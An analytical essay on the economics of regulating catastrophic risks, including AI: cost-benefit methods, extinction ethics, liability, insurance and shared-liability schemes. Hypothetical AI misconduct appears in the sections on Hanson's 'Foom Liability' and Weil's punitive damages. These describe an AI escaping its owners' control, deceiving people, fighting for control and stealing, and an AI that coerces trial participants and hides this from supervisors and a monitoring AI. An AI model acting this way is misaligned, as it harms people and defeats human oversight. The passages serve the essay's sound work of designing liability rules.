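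Break-even analysis is useful when an agency can't estimate the probability of a disaster, because the agency only has to judge whether a rule would reduce that probability enough to justify its cost. Experts who can't agree on the probability of an AI disaster may still agree that a cheap reporting rule reduces it by one in 100,000, or that an expensive ban would have to reduce it by more than is plausible. If they disagree about that too, the method doesn't help the agency decide. OMB warned agencies not to give the impression of certainty in such cases.

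GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) reports only minor wording changes to the relevant part of the draft. OMB published the final text in November 2023, but an executive order (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Dudley (2025) dates the revocation to February 2025. The 2003 circular also allows break-even analysis, so agencies can still use the method on catastrophes. Neither version governs state legislatures, so the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois never had to pass such a test.

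The revocation also restored the 2003 circular's presumption, which the revision had dropped, that agencies should generally be neutral between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Suppose someone with an income of $100,000 faces a one-in-100 chance of losing $90,000 of it. Her expected loss is $900, but each dollar is worth more to her as her income falls. On OMB's estimate, a 1 per cent rise in income makes a further dollar worth about 1.4 per cent less. At that rate, she would pay about $3,700 to remove the risk.

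Dudley objected in her comment on the draft that regulation covers large populations, for which the average over many trials matters more. That is right for smoking, where one person's good luck offsets another's bad luck and the yearly total hardly changes. Her argument is much less convincing for a catastrophe that hits everyone at once, because society gets only one trial. OMB conceded that it is often reasonable to ignore attitudes to risk when a rule has modest effects on each person, but insisted that regulations also reduce some risks that are too large and concentrated to treat this way.

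Business groups attacked the change by citing critics of the precautionary principle. OMB replied that the principle urges "a degree of caution in excess of the welfare-maximizing choice", while its method measures what people would pay to avoid a risk. So a defender of markets can give extra weight to large, uninsurable losses without departing from ordinary economics, and she needs a special principle only if she wants more caution than that. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for OMB, still thinks a revision is warranted because research on regulatory analysis has advanced so much since 2003.

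### Several catastrophes at once

Even an economist who measures catastrophes on the same scale as ordinary harms can't always evaluate them one at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck consider a society that faces several threats, such as a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change. They show that averting all of them may be a mistake even if averting each one alone would be worth the cost.

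Their reasoning is about what people have left to live on. Suppose five separate dangers threaten a society's consumption. People would give up 20 per cent of it for ever to be rid of any one of them, and getting rid of one costs 15 per cent. Each project passes its own test. But the second project takes 15 per cent of an income that the first has already reduced, so the sacrifice hurts more each time. On one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, Martin and Pindyck's formula scores a plan by multiplying the share of consumption left by a number that starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for each danger removed. (Giving up 20 per cent to remove one danger scores 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the same as doing nothing, as it should.)

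| Dangers removed | Share of consumption left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| One | 85% | 1.06 |
| Two | 72% | 1.08 |
| Three | 61% | 1.07 |
| Four | 52% | 1.04 |
| Five | 44% | Just under 1.00 |

The society should remove two of the dangers and accept the other three. Removing all five is slightly worse than doing nothing, even though each project would be well worth its cost on its own.

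The effect disappears when the costs are small. A reporting rule that costs $90 million a year doesn't make Americans noticeably poorer, so an agency can assess it without considering other risks such as pandemics. A long halt to AI development could cost several per cent of future income, so the case for one is incomplete unless it also considers what else that income could pay for.

### What safer AI would be worth

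*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a virus that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of the population, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

Jones's rough calculation uses the ordinary value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than a year's output per American. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, the payment is more than 5 per cent of national output a year. That is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole danger. Jones then built a model in which spending removes only part of the danger, and the result depends heavily on how well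 the spending works. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year, or roughly $300 billion, could be justified even if nobody valued future generations.

The weakest figure is the effectiveness of the spending. Jones had to assume it, since nobody has measured how much $300 billion would reduce the danger, and if it would not reduce it at all, the right amount to spend is nothing. The value of a life is also uncertain at this scale. OMB notes that it applies only to small risks, and that many of the estimates come from jobs with a yearly chance of death of around one in 10,000. A 1 per cent risk over twenty years is about five in 10,000 a year, which is not far outside that range. A 20 per cent risk would be far outside it, and the same calculation would then require $2 million from each person.

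Jones's result gives defenders of markets a strong case for acting on AI without any special principle. Like any argument from expected harm, it also commits them to stricter control of air pollution. A 1 per cent chance of extinction spread over twenty years gives each person a one in 2,000 risk of death each year, and outdoor air pollution kills almost exactly that share of the world's population annually. If the AI risk justifies spending up to 5 per cent of output, so does air pollution, at least where the air is as bad as the world average. The figure would be lower in the United States, where the air is cleaner, but it would still support far more control of exhaust fumes than most critics of regulation accept.

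Cost-benefit analysis can also recommend accepting a large risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones weighed this risk against higher living standards, assuming that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year of use. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, they should use AI for about 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra income falls somewhat faster as people get richer, they should stop after four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4 per cent. The two results differ only because of the assumption about how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich.

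### Whether many deaths at once are worse

All these calculations treat a million deaths in one event as a million times as bad as one death. Catastrophe aversion is the judgment that deaths in one large event are worse than the same number spread over separate events. If that judgment is sound, size changes the kind of harm, and regulators should not simply add up the deaths.

A small degree of catastrophe aversion would reverse the ranking of the technology and the product. Suppose a regulator counts N deaths in one event as N to the power of 1.17. A million deaths then count as roughly ten million, and a one-in-10,000 chance of them comes to about 1,000 deaths a year, the same as the product. At a power of 2, the technology would count as 100 million deaths a year, many times the number smoking causes worldwide. So a regulator who adopts catastrophe aversion has to decide how strong it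 should be, and the evidence is little help in choosing.

The principle also conflicts with fairness, as Ralph Keeney found in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a plant with two workers can be run in two ways. Under the first, one worker will certainly die and the other is completely safe. Under the second, each independently faces a 50 per cent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Most people think it fairer to share the risk, but sharing it creates a one-in-four chance that both workers die, which cannot happen under the first arrangement. Keeney proved more generally that if risks are independent and only the number of deaths matters, preferring to spread risk more equally implies preferring gambles that might kill many over the certain loss of a few. An official who wants both equal risks and fewer large disasters will therefore sometimes have to choose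 between them.

People can face equal risks without dying together if one person's death means another's survival, as when a coin toss decides which of two workers dies. This doesn't help much with AI or a reactor, where the same accident threatens everyone.

If the public were strongly averse to catastrophe, a democratic government might defer to that aversion regardless of the theory. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the evidence in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017) and found little consistent support for such an aversion. In a number of studies, people choosing between one large accident and several small ones with the same expected death toll were indifferent or even preferred the large one. That preference is defensible, since a rare large accident leaves a good chance that nobody dies.

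In an earlier British study, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked people about safety on the London Underground, where one fire or collision can kill dozens. Respondents did not want to pay more per death avoided just because many people might die at once. But they wanted to pay about 50% more per death avoided than on the roads, apparently because passengers have so little control over the danger. Seeming aversion to catastrophe may therefore be a dislike of helplessness. The surveys covered ordinary accidents, though, so they are weak evidence of what people would think of an event that killed a million.

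Some regulators have adopted catastrophe aversion anyway. Dutch policy on hazardous installations such as chemical plants used a guideline that set the tolerable yearly chance of an accident at one in 1,000 divided by the square of the number of deaths. That is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people, and one in ten million for one that kills 100 or more. The tolerable probability falls a hundredfold when the toll rises tenfold, so the regulator accepts only a tenth as many expected deaths from the larger accident. A rule based on expected harm would have allowed the larger accident a yearly chance of one in a million.

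The Dutch used this formula as a benchmark for local decisions, and it makes sense for accidents of the size they had in mind. It becomes absurd for an AI catastrophe that could kill a million people, because it would permit a yearly chance of only one in a million billion. No developer could show that its system was that safe, and no car factory or power station could either if someone could describe a way it might kill a million people. The rule would in effect ban anything that someone could imagine causing a catastrophe.

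A simpler reason to think large disasters worse is that they cause further losses. If a million people die in one region in a week, hospitals collapse, businesses fail, and survivors die of things that doctors would normally treat. A million deaths spread across the world over a year do not have these effects. Counting only the immediate deaths therefore underestimates a catastrophe. But an analyst can add the further losses to the total and keep using the single scale, so these losses are no reason to change the rule.

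About 30 people died in the Chernobyl accident and its immediate aftermath. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of those most exposed to the radiation might eventually die from it. Outdoor air pollution kills about that many people in nine hours. Most of the radiation deaths would be from cancers spread over decades and hard to distinguish from other cancers, so they resemble deaths from soot much more than deaths in a plane crash. But the accident also drove more than 300,000 people from their homes and made a large area unusable. If the size of a possible accident justifies the special controls on nuclear power, the relevant measure of size is the damage to whole communities, not the number of deaths in one event.

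### The end of humanity

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that human extinction stands apart from all other catastrophes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

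Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first would kill 7.92 billion and the second 80 million more, so the second is only slightly worse if we count deaths alone. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and Parfit noted that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Extinction would kill those 80 million people and also prevent the births of everyone who might have descended from them.

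Counting the future people lost to extinction does not strictly require a new decision rule, because one can add them to the loss and multiply by the probability as before. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths if only living people count, but about ten million expected lives lost if one also counts ten trillion people who would otherwise have lived. So a regulator who seems to give extinction special treatment may be using the ordinary rule and counting people whom others leave out.

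Ethicists disagree deeply about whether the people whom extinction would prevent from existing count. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that they do not, at least on a contractualist view. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to any principle that permitted it. A person who never exists has no standpoint from which to object and loses nothing by not being born. Finneron-Burns also does not think the loss of civilisation and rational life gives any particular person a complaint. On her view, extinction would still be wrong if it killed people, caused them pain, or left them in despair because humanity had no future, but it would wrong no one if everybody freely chose not to have children.

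Many people find that last result hard to accept, because it seems a terrible loss if a species that might have flourished for a billion years dies out, even peacefully. Finneron-Burns can agree that this would be sad while denying that it would wrong anyone, and it is unclear whether governments should regulate to prevent losses that wrong no one. Her view fits the economics of externalities better than Parfit's does, since people who will never exist are not obviously third parties. But it gives defenders of markets little reason to worry less about AI, because the feared disaster would kill everyone now alive, and each of them has as strong a complaint as a person can have.

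In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad challenges the argument on different grounds. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count in full, but denies that preventing extinction has the astronomical value his opponents claim. He objects to combining that claim with pessimism about the danger, such as Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Thorstad shows that, counterintuitively, a greater danger often makes protection less valuable.

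His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and assumes the same risk of extinction, r, in each. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, because humanity will probably not last much longer than that, and of nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose a policy removes this century's risk completely and leaves later risks unchanged. At 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 4v without the policy. With it, humanity is certain to live through this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v, so the gain is v, the value of one century. The gain is also exactly v at 0.1 per cent, because the future is much longer but the policy removes a much smaller danger. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in both cases. A policy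 that cuts the risk by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundred times more when the starting risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

One could reply that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one, and Thorstad models this too. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50 times its value when the risk is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the distance, the figures are 4.5 times and 49,950 times. Faster growth makes protection more valuable, but it also means that a high estimate of risk weakens the case for protection more. If all centuries were equally valuable and the starting risk were 20 per cent, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every century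 would be worth five-ninths of a century.

The pessimist's best reply is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. The future is then worth 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000. The gain is 200 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. Someone might believe the hypothesis about AI because a safely built system could help guard against later dangers. Thorstad thinks it is poorly supported. It requires the risk to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, through technologies that nobody has yet invented.

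Thorstad's argument does not affect Jones's, because Jones counted only people now alive. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable, and one extra century of human life is an enormous benefit by any regulator's standards. His models undermine the claim that even the smallest reduction in extinction risk outweighs preventing any ordinary harm. On his simplest model, a policy that cut this century's risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

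Parfit's comparison separates the four test cases more sharply than catastrophe aversion does, because some people think AI could end humanity, while smoking, fine particles and reactor accidents cannot. But the argument gives extra weight only to extinction, or to a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It does not support the American state laws, which apply once 50 people might die in one incident, or treating a disaster that kills a million people as worse than the sum of its losses.

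## Firms that could not pay for the damage

Economists who treat a catastrophe as a very large ordinary harm want whoever causes it to bear the cost, as they do with factory smoke. If the harm is large enough, this is impossible, because the company responsible would run out of money long before it had paid everyone. Defenders of markets rely on the prospect of paying damages to keep firms careful, and above a certain sum that prospect stops working. They therefore have a reason to treat such harms differently, even if they think a catastrophe is no worse than the sum of its losses. Ball uses a version of this argument to defend his own exception.

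### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects the firm's behaviour.

Suppose an AI firm worth $1 billion is about to release a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. A $100 million precaution would halve that chance, saving society an expected $500 million, five times its cost. But the firm cannot lose more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and the precaution would reduce that by $5 million. Even rational managers who know the odds would not spend $100 million to save the firm $5 million.

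How much this matters depends on the price of the precaution as well as the wealth of the firm. If the same precaution cost $1 million, the firm would take it. A firm worth $20 billion would break even on the $100 million version, although it could pay for only a fifth of the damage. Rich companies may therefore take cheap precautions but skip expensive ones that are worth the money to everybody else.

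Shavell also pointed out that a firm that could not pay for the damage it might cause will start projects it should not. He gave the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it counts only the losses it could be made to pay for.

The firm's incentive to take precautions depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers proper, so a firm that takes the precaution escapes liability. In the example, this doubles the reward for taking it from $5 million to $10 million. Shavell therefore found the problem less severe under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, reaches the opposite ranking for precautions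 that cost money, so the theory does not settle which rule is better. Under either rule, the reward in the example is far below the $100 million needed.

The firm is also unlikely to insure itself voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that no court could make it pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70 per cent of the premium on such losses. For the AI firm, the share is 99 per cent.

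The person who does the harm may be even poorer than the developer. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that terrorists who used AI to build a weapon would be liable for the deaths, but a lawsuit would neither deter them nor recover much money. That raises the question of whether the developer should be liable instead.

### Racing and free-riding

Two other market failures lead firms to take too little care, even when they can pay for the damage. One is the race that Kolt described. Suppose two rich AI firms could each delay a release by three months for more testing. The delay costs a firm $100 million and saves it $500 million in expected damages, but a firm that delays alone also loses $1 billion of business to its rival, leaving it $600 million worse off. If its rival delays, it gains $1 billion by going ahead, but only $400 million by delaying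 too. So neither firm delays, although each would be $400 million better off if both did.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk reasoning in this way. Musk said he had been slow to pursue AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were coming whether or not he took part, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the news agency ANI. The two firms in the example would also want to coordinate, but companies that agree to slow down together may also be agreeing to compete less, as a cartel does. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt.

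The other failure is that firms have too little reason to fund safety research that also benefits their rivals. A tool that detects dangerous behaviour in one company's models may work on everyone's, and rivals can copy it. If the tool costs $300 million to develop and would save each of ten firms $100 million, it is worth $1 billion to them together, but no single firm would save enough to justify paying for it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) suggests prizes, subsidies and government research to address this problem.

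Competitive races and research that benefits firms that did not fund it are both common in industries that pose no catastrophic risk. Car makers race to release new models, and much medical research benefits companies that did not pay for it. Both market failures are reasons for public action on AI, but they don't distinguish catastrophes from ordinary harms. Of the three failures, only the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm cannot pay for the damage it causes, necessarily gets worse as the possible damage grows.

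### Compulsory insurance

One of Shavell's remedies is to require firms to insure against the full harm. An insurer that covered all $100 billion in the example would have to charge at least $1 billion. If it can check that the firm has taken the precaution, it can reduce the premium to $500 million, so the firm saves $500 million by spending $100 million. Insurance also gives the firm the right incentive when it decides whether to release the system, because the precaution and the premium together cost $600 million and the firm will go ahead only if it expects to earn more than that.

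If the insurer can't check how careful a firm is, the premium is $1 billion whether or not the firm takes care, so the firm saves nothing by being careful. It may then take even less care than an uninsured firm, which at least risks its own assets. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200 million that had to carry a $1 billion policy. It might cut back on training its operators because the insurer could not see how well it trained them. An insurer can check whether a company has installed a safety device more easily than whether its staff behave carefully, and much of the safety of an AI model depends on how people train, test and monitor it.

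Shavell also considered requiring firms to own a minimum sum, but this would shut out some that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause. If a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage but its expected harm is only $100,000, a requirement to own $2 million excludes owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) noted that insurance requirements can also exclude firms with few assets. The other remedies he considered were letting courts take the assets of a parent company and having the state threaten managers with prison.

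Finally, a regulator could require firms to take specific precautions. This works even if a firm couldn't pay for the damage, provided the regulator knows what to require. But a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it may still go ahead with a project that isn't worth the risk.

Experts disagree about whether insurers make their customers safer in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out a framework for predicting when they do. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so has a professional interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

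In Trout's model, insured customers take less care because someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of each loss, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information.

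Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers injured by a company's products have some power to punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but bystanders do not. Trout recommends requiring the largest AI developers to carry insurance limited to catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide it, and no developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout thinks a broad requirement with shallow cover would work less well, and does not expect the recommended arrangement to arise without government action.

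### Damages for near misses

Economist Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* combines strict liability and compulsory insurance with extra damages for accidents that could have been much worse. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, changes its goals without its owners noticing or acting, escapes their control, and kills everyone. Hanson doubts this will happen soon, but he argues that such a specific chain of events should produce many near misses for each complete disaster, so penalties for near misses would also give firms a reason to prevent the disaster.

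He proposes damages of D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
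- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Hanson does not set values for M and F. If M is $1 million and F is 3, the owner of an AI that does $10 million of harm would owe $11 million with none of these signs present, $891 million with four, and about $72 billion with all eight. Hanson chose strict liability because nobody yet knows how much care is proper, which is also why the law applies it to dynamite and pet tigers.

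Under the formula, courts would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. People who disagree about the danger could adopt it and argue only about M and F. That argument might be just as hard to settle, because the right multiplier depends on how often near misses turn into disasters. Still, Hanson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, as saying the scheme might help if it were enforced worldwide.

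In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants developers to pay for the risk of such disasters when a smaller accident reveals it, and he would have juries estimate that risk directly.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into joining and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so he would award each participant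 $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The calculation amounts to P = N × C/C_T, where P is one person's punitive award, C is her ordinary damages, C_T is the total expected ordinary damages, and N (unlike Hanson's N) is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains how this affects developers' incentives. A developer that reduces N pays less, even if small accidents remain as common. A developer that only makes small accidents rarer saves on ordinary damages, but its expected punitive damages stay the same unless it eliminates small accidents altogether.

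This works because C_T is the harm expected before release, not the harm that occurs. The $20 million award is right if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance was only one in ten, C_T is $1 million and each participant should receive $200 million. The developer would have paid nothing nine times out of ten, so the award has to be ten times as large to charge for the whole risk.

Awards on this scale could bankrupt a developer. Suppose the firm worth $1 billion is ten times as likely to have a near miss as a disaster. Damages for a near miss would have to be $10 billion to reflect the full expected harm, but the firm could pay only a tenth of that. If the precaution halves the chance of both events, it would save the firm about $55 million instead of $5 million, which is much better but still not enough. Weil therefore wants compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous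 capabilities. A developer who could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to supply the capital, could not deploy the model.

The proposal would also require changes to American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial. Weil says state courts could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers will be more careful only if they know about the liability in advance.

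### Reactor owners and AI developers who share the bill

The United States already makes companies pay for one another's nuclear accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the new nuclear industry's liability and guarantee some money for victims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owners of commercial reactors take on all liability, up to the limit, for damage to the public, and they must waive most of their legal defences after a severe radioactive release.

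Each reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. A 5 per cent surcharge on these contributions can bring the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress must decide whether to provide more. Owners need contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they could take over six years to pay their full share.

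No American accident has reached the second layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Cover was already available when the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave, and adjusters advanced them money for living expenses. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

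The Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Because it involved three reactors, the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or victims to bear more than $42 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters say that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all.

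Both can be right, because a scheme that compensates people well may do little to deter accidents. The second layer charges every reactor equally, so a careful owner would pay as much for someone else's accident as a careless one. A plant with six of NuScale's small 77-megawatt reactors would be exempt from this layer and need at most $74 million of insurance. Its total liability would be capped at $560 million, and the federal government would pay the part above the insurance.

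Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or through private insurers. A liability cap would remove their incentive to take precautions where he thinks it matters most.

If an AI developer caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, Friedman would make the other developers cover the rest, in proportion to how risky they were rather than in equal shares. A formula might estimate each developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The developer at fault would normally have to exhaust its own means first, so it could not shift the first losses to its rivals. Friedman allows exceptions where bankruptcy would make things worse, for instance if the firm's assets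 might go to more dangerous owners. The other developers could then lend it the money.

Friedman hopes that developers would monitor one another and share safety tools, because each would lose money from a rival's disaster. They could also cite safety as a reason to keep newcomers out. The plan depends on courts finding the company that caused the disaster liable, and it can cover damage only up to the amount the industry can pay. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Damage on that scale from an AI-assisted epidemic would exceed any fund the industry could provide.

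The remedies give very different results for the firm worth $1 billion. The precaution costs $100 million, and near misses are again ten times as likely as the disaster.

| Rule | What the precaution saves |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $5 million |
| Negligence, no insurance | $10 million |
| Strict liability shared by ten such firms | $5 million for the firm, $50 million for the ten together |
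| Strict liability with near-miss damages, no insurance | About $55 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check | $500 million |
| Full insurance, but the insurer can't check | Nothing |

Of these, only insurance with effective checks makes the precaution worth taking, and it would require a $100 billion policy, 200 times the coverage insurers will sell for a nuclear site. If no insurer will write the policy and the release goes ahead, a regulator would have to require the precaution.

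### Paying people before the disaster

Nate Soares, who spent years on technical AI safety research and now wants governments to halt AI development, compares this kind of risk-taking to theft. He says that someone who takes huge risks with other people's lives, keeps the profits if all goes well and leaves them with the losses if it doesn't is in effect stealing from them. On this argument, a society that protects property should treat imposing a risk one cannot pay for like any other theft.

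Insurance normally solves this problem. Suppose a hundred people each own $1 million and have a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage. None could pay for the damage alone. If each contributes $100,000, the fund can pay for one accident, the number expected on average.

Insurance does not work for extinction, because an insurer that would never have to pay a claim would sell cover at a very low price. Soares concludes that the developer must instead pay the premium to the people at risk, in advance, as compensation for putting them in danger. At $9 million per statistical life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost the developer $9 a person, or $72 billion for everyone alive. A 1 per cent chance would cost $90,000 a person, or $720 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

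Soares does not think any existing institution could collect such payments. He turns to states as a last resort because only they have managed anything similar, as with nuclear weapons. His argument is still useful to defenders of markets, since it bases the case for stopping AI developers on a rule against theft that they already accept.

Money may not be enough to justify exposing people to the risk. People put very different prices on their own lives, and some would not accept a serious risk for any sum. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal would stop the project. If an official instead set one price for everyone, people would receive compensation for a risk they never agreed to. Whether that is enough depends on whether imposing the risk requires their consent.

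### Disputed odds and the power to set premiums

There would be no courts after human extinction, and a smaller disaster might also leave them unable to function. Near-miss damages and advance payments both address this by collecting the money before the catastrophe. But near-miss damages work only if near misses occur, and Weil concedes that developers who do not expect any may take too much risk. Some dangerous behaviour does give warning, as the AI break-ins of 2026 suggest, but a system could also hide its aims until it was able to succeed. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. To address this, Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk.

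Near-miss damages would also rest on disputed probabilities. In Weil's clinical trial example, the punitive damages would be $200 million if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent, and $20 billion if it put the chance at 2 per cent. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends at least implicitly on some estimate, and that a jury would know more than a regulator who acted before release, because it would have seen how the system failed.

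That is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but a jury needs more precision than a regulator does. A regulator using break-even analysis doesn't have to estimate the chance of disaster, whereas a jury has to name a figure, and the amount the developer owes changes in proportion to it. An insurer also has to choose a figure when it sets a premium, though it risks its own money if the figure is too low.

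A critic of Soares objected that the charge punishes people for harm that someone expects them to cause, and worried that the officials who set it could use it against activities that a free society should allow. Hanson's list of warning signs would limit officials' discretion, as would letting competing insurers set the price. But competing insurers may underprice the risk to win customers, which is one reason Trout prefers a single insurer for the largest AI developers. If cover is compulsory, a single insurer can stop a company by refusing to sell it a policy, so the policy works as a licence. Weil admits that his insurance requirement is partly a form of regulation.

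Another critic calculated what developers might owe under Soares's scheme. He took a forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity before 2100, valued the world at 20 times its annual output, and divided the bill into 77 yearly payments of about $100 billion. The arithmetic is right, since annual output of roughly $100 trillion makes the world worth $2,000 trillion, and 0.38 per cent of that is $7.6 trillion, or about $99 billion a year. By the same method, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of ending the world would owe about $1 million a year.

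The bill depends heavily on how the world is valued. Posner's minimum of $600 trillion would reduce it to about $30 billion a year, while valuing eight billion lives at $9 million each would raise it to about $3.6 trillion. Even the largest bill might be worth paying if AI brought enormous benefits, and Soares would let developers borrow against their future success. But a developer captures only part of the benefit, so the charge could stop a project that would leave people better off on average. To avoid this, Weil would subsidize the benefits while still charging for the risk. The same critic pointed out that if developers could pay in promises, a company that planned to keep 10 per cent of an immense future could offer to keep 9 per cent and call its debt settled, without making anyone safer.

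The one-in-25-million case is harder to answer because few university laboratories could pay $1 million a year, and nobody can reliably tell a risk that small from no risk at all. Exempting risks below some level would avoid the problem, but Phillips-Robins's argument shows how hard it is to justify any particular cut-off. Near-miss damages have an advantage here, since a scientist whose work never causes an accident would not be charged.

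### Which harms no firm could pay for

The tobacco industry could not pay for the deaths it causes. Tobacco kills nearly half a million Americans a year, which at $9 million per death comes to over $4 trillion. But these deaths occur steadily, so a government can charge for the harm as each pack is sold, and a company that can't afford the charge goes out of business before the debt builds up. Most of the harm also falls on smokers themselves, so much of the case for making the company pay depends on the argument about internalities.

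Fine particles harm third parties, but the government can charge polluters for the damage. A power station that causes 20 deaths a year could pay $180 million annually, so the case for taxing soot instead of relying on lawsuits doesn't depend on the risk of bankruptcy.

Nuclear reactors and advanced AI differ from smoking and soot because a company might cause no serious harm for decades and then cause more in a week than it could ever repay. The company might be able to afford the average yearly damages, but no one can charge it for them without estimating the probability of a disaster. The principle therefore separates smoking and soot from nuclear accidents and the worst AI disasters, as a defender of markets would hope.

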